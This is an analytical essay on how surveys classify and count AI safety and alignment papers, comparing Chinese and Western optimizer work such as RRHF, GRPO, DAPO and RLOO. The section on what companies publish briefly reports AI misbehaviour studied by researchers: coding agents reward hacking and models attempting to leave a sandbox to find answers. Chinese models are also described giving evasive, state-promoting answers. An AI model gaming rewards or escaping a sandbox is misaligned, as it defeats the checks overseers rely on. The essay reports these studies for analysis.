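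Delaney and colleagues use a narrower subject, safe AI development, which means developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This is close to the risk sense of alignment. Yet their largest category, with 31 of the 80 papers, is "enhancing human feedback", and they name RLHF as a key technique in it. They define the category as better ways of using human preferences where people might struggle to judge an AI system's output. In one of their examples, two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide. RRHF and ReMax also concern RLHF, but they reduce the computing resources needed for preference training and do not help a judge who cannot follow the answer.

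The three compilers write that RLHF began as a safety technique but also makes models more useful, and that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research.

Strauss and colleagues use the broadest definition of alignment. It includes post-training interventions such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, work on making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and research on deception and reward hacking. A paper must first qualify as safety and reliability research to be placed in this category. Their wording leaves it unclear whether GRPO and DAPO count. Training a model to solve mathematics problems more consistently could arguably make it more reliable, but an answer key is neither human nor AI feedback.

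This breadth affects their conclusions. They criticize companies for concentrating on alignment and testing while neglecting what happens after a product is released, such as the spread of misinformation or the use of chatbots in medicine. They also note that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. If post-training counts as alignment, a company can increase its alignment output by improving its product. A high count would then be consistent with their criticism and would not show that the company was unusually careful.

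The conference tracker sorts papers into four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It counts only the first class as safety, so research on reducing false statements would usually fall outside its total, while ETO and Strauss and colleagues could both include it. It assigns each safety paper to one of 17 topics. Alignment training has 457 papers, about a fifth of the total, behind interpretability with 657.

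### How titles and keywords affect the labels

Delaney and colleagues read the title and abstract of each candidate paper, and the rest of the paper if they were unsure. They assigned each included paper to a single category and used a language model to check their choices. They found some candidates by searching a preprint server for titles with terms related to safe AI development, so they would have missed a relevant preprint whose title lacked such a term unless one of the companies had also posted it on its website. Errors in their code also excluded some relevant papers from the first version of the study, which they later corrected.

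ETO's database is too large for people to read, so its staff trained a classifier to imitate their judgement. They first labelled a sample of articles according to the definition. Next, they wrote simple labelling rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right for at least 74 percent of the articles they flagged in a test sample. The combined rules assigned provisional labels to a much larger set of articles, and the classifier learned from those labels. The staff then checked the classifier on articles they had set aside and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in the database.

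If a keyword rule linked the word "alignment" to safety, the classifier could learn the same association. It might then accept a paper on a faster optimizer because the paper uses the language of alignment, even though a person following ETO's guidance would call it general efficiency research. The 74 percent threshold applies to the individual rules, so it doesn't measure how often the finished classifier makes this mistake. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that all its totals are estimates.

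Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "risk", "evaluation" and "alignment", which removed about half of the papers. They then asked an OpenAI language model whether each remaining paper belonged, and it rejected around two-thirds. They call the model o3-mini in some places and o4-mini or GPT-4o-mini in others, which would make the classification harder to repeat.

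None of the four Chinese papers has one of those search words in its title, so a search could match them only by their abstracts. RRHF's title contains "Align" and ReMax's contains "Aligning", but neither contains the exact word "alignment". A search for every word beginning with "align" would match these two titles but not the other two.

The tracker's compilers gave titles and abstracts to DeepSeek's V4 Flash language model and published its reasoning for each safety paper. A language model can use context that a keyword search ignores, but this one had only the researchers' own description of their work. If Li and colleagues had titled the ReMax paper "A Memory-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Method for Language Models" and written the abstract to match, the model would have had much less basis for classifying it as alignment training rather than general capabilities.

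OpenAI presented its InstructGPT work under two titles. The announcement on its website was called "Aligning language models to follow instructions", while the paper by Ouyang and colleagues was called "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback". Strauss and colleagues found that their dataset contained the announcement, without its citations, but apparently not the paper.

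### The four methods under each rule

The table applies the five schemes to the four papers. Entries in ordinary type follow from a paper's date, venue or institutions. Entries in italics are inferences from the schemes' published definitions, not labels copied from their datasets. Because the Western schemes would exclude all four papers based on institution, the table also shows how those schemes' definitions would apply if institutions didn't matter.

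| Scheme | RRHF | ReMax | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | *Probably in, as alignment* | *Probably in, as alignment* | *Probably out* | Out: too late |
| ETO | *Probably in* | *Uncertain* | *Probably out* | Out: too late |
| Conference tracker | *Probably in, as alignment training* | *Probably in, as alignment training* | Out: preprint | *Probably out, as general capabilities* |
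| Delaney and colleagues | Out: institution | Out: institution | Out: institution | Out: institution and date |
| The same, for any institution | *Uncertain* | *Uncertain* | *Probably out* | Out: too late |
| Strauss and colleagues | Out: institution | Out: institution | Out: institution | Out: institution |
| The same, for any institution | *Probably in, as alignment* | *Probably in, as alignment* | *Uncertain* | *Uncertain* |

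RRHF has the best overall claim to inclusion, because both its stated aim and its main experiments concern human preferences. The main doubt under Concordia AI's rule is whether its model qualifies. Yuan and colleagues used the original LLaMA, which came out between GPT-3 and Llama 2 and isn't among Concordia AI's examples of models that do or don't qualify. ReMax is safer on that point because Li and colleagues trained Llama 2, but their paper has less to do with human preferences.

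ETO requires a paper's main subject to qualify, and says that a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. ReMax is uncertain under this rule because an annotator who thinks it is about aligning models would include it, while one who thinks it is about saving memory and time would leave it out. Three of the four advantages that Li and colleagues list would support leaving it out.

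GRPO probably doesn't meet Concordia AI's rule for inclusion. The stated aim of DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced it, is to improve mathematical reasoning rather than safety. The DeepSeekMath model may also not count as frontier AI, because it is specialized, modest in size and has no obvious dangerous use.

Of the schemes compared here, as their compilers actually applied them, only the tracker's result for DAPO depends on the paper's subject. The others exclude DAPO because of its date or institution, so its absence from their totals is not evidence that their compilers consider reasoning methods irrelevant to alignment. If ETO's data were extended by a year, DAPO's date would no longer exclude it, but the guidance on general accuracy and benchmark gains probably still would.

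Concordia AI and the conference tracker both publish their lists of papers, so anyone can check these inferences. A paper's recorded label would show how the compilers or their software applied the rule to that paper, though they may have applied it incorrectly.

### How much optimizer papers could change the totals

If a different inclusion rule adds *k* papers to a survey of *N*, the total rises by a fraction *k*/*N*. The additions in this table are hypothetical, and no scheme has a separate count of optimizer papers.

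| Existing count | Size | Hypothetical addition | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, monthly rate to May 2024 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Concordia AI, monthly rate in 2024 | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| ETO, Chinese articles | 6,772 | 500 | 7% |
| ETO, articles with an Alibaba author | 125 | 20 | 16% |

If Chinese groups published ten optimizer papers a month, including them would raise Concordia AI's rate from 15 papers a month to 25, an increase of two-thirds. ETO's Chinese total is much larger, so ten more papers a month throughout 2023 and 2024 would add 240 papers, or 3.5 percent. Adding 500 papers would raise that total by only about 7 percent.

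An extra 500 papers would also be hard to distinguish from errors in ETO's classification. If one in ten of its Chinese articles were a false positive, that would be about 677 articles, more than the 500 optimizer papers. For China as a whole, improving the classifier might matter more than deciding whether GRPO counts as alignment research. Twenty papers would visibly change Alibaba's total, though, because that total is small.

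The calculation for Concordia AI assumes that none of the ten papers is already in its count, which is unlikely if that count includes work like RRHF. Suppose 3 of the 15 papers a month propose optimizers for human preferences. A surveyor who rejected all optimizers would count 12 papers a month, while one who surveyed the same literature but kept those three and added ten on reasoning would count 25, about twice as many.

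A broader rule can also change the apparent trend. Concordia AI's count rose about 160 percent, from about 7 papers a month in 2023 to 18 in 2024. If the broader rule added one paper a month in 2023 and ten in 2024, the count would rise 250 percent, from 8 to 28. Nearly half of that increase would reflect interest in optimizers, but a reader who saw only the total would attribute all of it to interest in safety.

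Removing papers has the opposite effect. Without the 31 papers on enhancing human feedback, the total in the study by Delaney and colleagues would fall from 80 to 49. The share for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works from its internal parts, would rise from 24 to 39 percent, even though the companies had published nothing more on it. Excluding only optimizer papers would have a smaller effect, because not all of the 31 concern ordinary RLHF.

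Changing which papers count as safety research could affect the conference tracker's ranking of topics more than its total. Alignment training is 200 papers behind interpretability, the largest topic. If the tracker now counts 201 optimizer papers as general capabilities, moving them to alignment training would put it in first place. Those 201 papers would be less than 1 percent of the roughly 24,000 that the three conferences accepted in 2025 and the part of 2026 that the tracker covers, and adding them would raise the total number of safety papers by less than 9 percent.

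Decisions about single papers matter even more when surveys count citations instead of papers. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations for all its research on generative AI. They note that the InstructGPT paper, which seems to be missing from that total, has about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would raise the company's total by 73 percent. Chinese institutions could see a similar effect. ETO lists 588 safety articles with a Tsinghua author, cited 56.5 times on average. If a classifier added one optimizer paper with a hypothetical 5,000 citations, the university's average would rise to about 65.

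## What the counts can show about China

Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). People often treat a rise like this, about 58 percent in ten months, as a sign that a country cares more about safety. However, a single month can be unusually busy, for instance before a conference deadline.

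The rise alone doesn't show that priorities changed. If Chinese groups also published 58 percent more AI papers of every kind, safety would still make up the same share of their work. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* makes a more useful comparison, finding that Chinese authors were less prevalent in safety than in AI research overall. Of about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, 12 percent had Chinese authors and 40 percent had American authors. ETO's data lacks some Chinese-language articles, which could lower the Chinese share, but ETO applied the same rule to every country.

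More papers don't guarantee safer models either. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, in the frontier models it monitors, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

### Two readings of the same papers

If a survey of alignment research includes optimizers, the Chinese work on RLHF methods that it counts can be read in two ways. It may show real engagement with alignment, because the researchers chose to work on fitting models to human preferences, or it may be capability work labeled as alignment. The commentators who come closest to these positions write about Chinese AI safety in general, not about optimizers.

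In a 2025 article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville describes a growing belief among Western researchers and developers that Chinese and Western views of safety are converging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment pointed to a safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville replies that the Chinese state uses the word "safety" largely for political control. He also distrusts the label, but because it may cover censorship rather than capability work. Ren and colleagues' term "safetywashing" fits the concern about capability work more closely, but they applied it to benchmarks, not to China.

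In ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, Nick Corvino finds some evidence that China is less concerned about AI risk and some that it has been won over to safety. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of money and jobs.

The second reading runs into trouble with GRPO and DAPO at once. Neither paper claims to be alignment research, so its authors cannot be using the word as cover. If either paper appears in an alignment total, the person counting supplied the label. For RRHF and ReMax, which do use the word, the readings lead to different expectations:

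| | Engagement with alignment | Capability work under a label |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Also publish on other safety topics | Publish mostly on reasoning and efficiency |
| Funding | Comes partly from money reserved for safety | Comes from general research and product budgets |
| Follow-up work | Improves rewards and oversight | Makes training faster or raises scores |

### The leading safety groups

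Concordia AI's list of leading safety groups, in *The State of AI Safety in China*, can be used to check the authors. A group made the list if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers in Concordia's dataset. People in those positions had probably guided the research. This rule was stricter than the one used in 2023, and the list shrank from 13 groups to 11 even though the field had grown. Five groups dropped out, two Tsinghua groups under Huang Minlie became one entry, and four groups joined.

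Seven of the eleven are university groups at Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. Three others are the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, Microsoft Research Asia, and ByteDance's Responsible AI team. None of these ten was the main team behind RRHF, ReMax, GRPO or DAPO. The ByteDance team qualified through work such as making a model forget selected material and watermarking its text, while DAPO came from Seed, a different part of the company. GRPO has the closest link to the list, because its first author, Zhihong Shao, had earlier written papers with Huang Minlie.

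Absence from Concordia AI's list of groups is only weak evidence of indifference. A group needs three papers to be listed, so RRHF could appear in the paper count without putting Alibaba on the list. The list came out in May 2024, three months after GRPO and before DAPO. It also relies on final authors, which suits universities, where a professor often signs last, better than companies whose papers have dozens of authors.

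A paper isn't safety research just because one of its authors is publicly concerned about AI risk. DAPO, for example, is a paper on competition mathematics, and one of the last authors listed is Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, who helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At meetings in 2023 and 2024, participants from China and the West issued joint declarations on dangers including a loss of control that could risk human extinction.

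According to EconoTimes, Concordia AI's 2026 edition identifies 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and reports that Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. Universities therefore still dominate, but the growth from 11 groups to 28 is harder to interpret, because a change in the threshold for inclusion can by itself lengthen or shorten the list.

### Funding and follow-up work

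Some Chinese money is reserved for alignment, but the known sums are small. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes a National Natural Science Foundation call for projects worth 3 million yuan, about $400,000, in which two of six research directions concerned safety, including ways to align large models with human values. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and describes independent Chinese safety work as having "basically no money". Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap, because a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. Chinese donation statistics have no separate category for AI safety, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

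Funding therefore can't show which of the two readings is correct. A Chinese researcher who cares about alignment will usually have to work at a university, a state-backed institute or a company, and many of these also build models. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has a dedicated safety programme and also develops the InternLM models. The same budget could pay both a sincere alignment researcher and a capability researcher.

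Follow-up work is more informative. Four months after RRHF, its first two authors, Zheng Yuan and Hongyi Yuan, published a paper on training models in mathematical reasoning. Ziniu Li applied ReMax to number prediction. GRPO's successors mostly address stability and efficiency, although DeepSeek has also used GRPO with a reward for harmlessness and has worked to stop its agents from cheating.

From this record, the RRHF and ReMax teams seem to have been interested in training methods generally, which fits the second reading better than the first. But this isn't evidence that they misused the word "alignment", which was ordinary vocabulary in their field. Both teams trained models on human preferences, and OpenAI had announced InstructGPT under a title beginning with "Aligning".

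### What the companies publish as safety

The work that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek present as safety work is a better guide to what they do about safety. Alibaba's recent publications are more closely related to alignment than RRHF is. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville describes a June 2026 paper on rewarding coding agents, in which Alibaba's Qwen team concludes that sustained optimization toward an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking. In September, another Alibaba group tested how readily models try to leave a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to look for answers. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tried most readily, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. The group did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

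DeepSeek has published a document on how it trains its models. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the company says there that it runs safety evaluations and adversarial tests and uses specialized data to bring models closer to human values. Colville considers DeepSeek the most forthcoming of the Chinese laboratories about its agents' misbehaviour during training, but warns that technical papers are no substitute for a reliable system of reporting incidents.

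ByteDance made the largest organizational change. In October 2026 its Seed division set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, which took in the Responsible AI team and some chat-model staff. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that Chinese developers had until then mostly handled alignment as part of company-wide compliance. The department's work includes alignment training, safety evaluation and preventing models from helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports a first hiring round of 10 researchers. Seed promised the department computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*.

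The head of the new department, Yan Lin, reports to Seed's chief, Wu Yonghui. The DAPO paper lists a Lin Yan and a Yonghui Wu. If these are the same people, ByteDance put someone with a background in reasoning research in charge of alignment. That would give the first reading some support, but only for what ByteDance did in 2026, not for DAPO. Lianhe Zaobao also reports that Seed regards safety and alignment as a core capability that determines whether models can be used at scale, so ByteDance's alignment work can be both sincere and good for the product.

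A department's name is no more reliable than a paper's title. TechNode reports that ByteDance also created a department for "AI data and safety". Its described work is finding, cleaning and generating training data and checking its quality. If someone measured ByteDance's interest in safety by counting the staff of departments with "safety" in their names, the count would include everyone in this department.

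Published test results give a stricter measure. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 of the models had published safety results of their own, and only nine results were available by launch. General assurances, such as those in DeepSeek's public document, did not count.

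The percentages are low partly because, according to Arab48, SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released eight sizes of a model and published thorough tests of only the largest would score one in eight. SemiAnalysis cautioned against using the figures to rank companies by safety and noted that companies may have run tests without publishing them.

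The figure also excludes tests by outsiders, since SemiAnalysis looked in model cards, release notes and technical reports. According to The Straits Times, the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a DeepSeek model through its public interface, without funding or special access from the company. Such work adds to public knowledge of a Chinese model's safety but provides no evidence about DeepSeek's own priorities.

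### The same rule for PPO, DPO and RLOO

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its 3.6 percent figure cannot show how far Chinese companies lag behind. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but that is not comparable to a share of all releases.

The same care applies to optimizers. PPO came from OpenAI, and direct preference optimization (DPO) came from Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford in 2023. Like RRHF, DPO learns from ranked responses without a critic. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues at the Canadian company Cohere proposed using REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to learn from human feedback.

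RLOO is very similar to GRPO. In RLOO, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others. If the rewards are 2, 4, 5 and 9, the baseline for the last response is (2 + 4 + 5)/3, or about 3.67.

| Reward | Minus group average | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | −4.00 | −1.18 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.33 | −0.39 |
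| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | +4 | +5.33 | +1.57 |

RLOO multiplies the differences from the group average by 4/3, and GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, about 2.55. GRPO also has a clipping rule and a KL term in its objective, but for a single prompt the two sets of advantages differ only in scale. A surveyor who lists RLOO as Western alignment research and GRPO as Chinese capability research is therefore relying entirely on the purpose of each paper. Classifying papers by purpose is defensible, but the surveyor has to do it for every paper.

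| Method | Origin | Count by stated aim | Count every optimizer usable for RLHF | Count no optimizers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | OpenAI | Out | In | Out |
| DPO | Stanford | In | In | Out |
| RLOO | Cohere | In | In | Out |
| RRHF | Alibaba and Tsinghua | In | In | Out |
| ReMax | CUHK-Shenzhen and others | In | In | Out |
| GRPO | DeepSeek and others | Out | In | Out |
| DAPO | ByteDance and others | Out | In | Out |

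None of the three rules is designed to favour a country, but applying one rule to China and another to its competitors distorts the comparison. Suppose Chinese groups publish 60 safety papers unrelated to optimizers and 90 papers on optimizers, while American groups publish 120 of the first kind and 60 of the second.

| Optimizers included | China | United States | Chinese papers per 100 American |
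|---|---|---|---|
| For neither country | 60 | 120 | 50 |
| For both | 150 | 180 | 83 |
| Only for China | 150 | 120 | 125 |
| Only for the United States | 60 | 180 | 33 |

China can appear to publish a third as much as the United States or a quarter more from the same 330 papers, depending on how they are counted. Including optimizers for both countries also changes the ratio, but readers can see why and dispute the rule. If the rule differs by country, readers may mistake the compiler's inconsistency for a national difference.

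This can happen without any intention to mislead, because surveys of one country or a few companies are easy to set side by side. Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers in one month, while Delaney and colleagues found 80 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 31 months, or 2.6 a month. These rates are not comparable, because the surveys define safety differently and one covers a country in 2026 while the other covers three companies up to 2024. Dividing one rate by the other would put China ahead by a meaningless factor of 22.

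### Assigning a paper to a country

Two entries on Concordia AI's 2024 list show that "Chinese" can be ambiguous. Researchers in the United States did the work that put ByteDance's Responsible AI team on the list, so *The State of AI Safety in China* leaves the team off its map of where the groups are. The other group, Microsoft Research Asia, works in China for an American company. Which of the two counts as Chinese depends on whether groups are classified by headquarters or by workplace.

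Which papers to count depends on the question. Someone asking whether Chinese companies pay for safety research should count the ByteDance papers, wherever the authors live. To estimate how many people in China can do such research, it makes more sense to leave those papers out and count Microsoft's.

ByteDance's new department will make it harder to assign papers to countries. Its jobs are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, The News International reports. Seed already has laboratories in mainland China, Singapore and the United States, according to UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控*. A paper might have five authors in Beijing, three in San Jose and two in Singapore. Counted by headquarters, it would be one Chinese paper. Counted by workplace, with full credit for each country, it would be one paper for each of the three. If the countries shared the credit, China would get 0.5,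 the United States 0.3 and Singapore 0.2. Full credit would make the national totals add up to more than the actual number of papers, which is harmless when ranking countries but misleading when calculating their shares.

### Safety as content control

Some work that Chinese authors call safety research serves the government's rules on speech. According to the China Media Project, standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The standards list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Some of the other risks match international concerns. A company must meet the regulator's standards before it can legally launch a model in China.

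Colville tested the effect by asking three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also promoted government initiatives.

Training a model to give such evasive answers is alignment in the post-training sense, since the model does what its developer wants. But this training works against what the user wants and does nothing to keep a capable system under human control. A classifier given only an abstract about "safety alignment" might not distinguish such training from research on keeping capable systems under control.

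Not all Chinese safety research is censorship. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, examine the network of institutions that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. Some of its members test models both for answers that the government thinks would harm China's image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer, Elmgren and Guest believe that the experts involved are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably supports the network mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions.

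A single paper can serve both purposes. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark tests ordinary standards of harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony. Anyone counting papers can therefore record which threats each one addresses. If 50 papers on "safety alignment" included 20 on political content alone, 20 on dangerous behaviour alone and 10 on both, 30 would be relevant to dangerous behaviour, or 20 without the mixed papers. The same record should cover Western papers, some of which are about protecting the reputation of the company that sells a chatbot.
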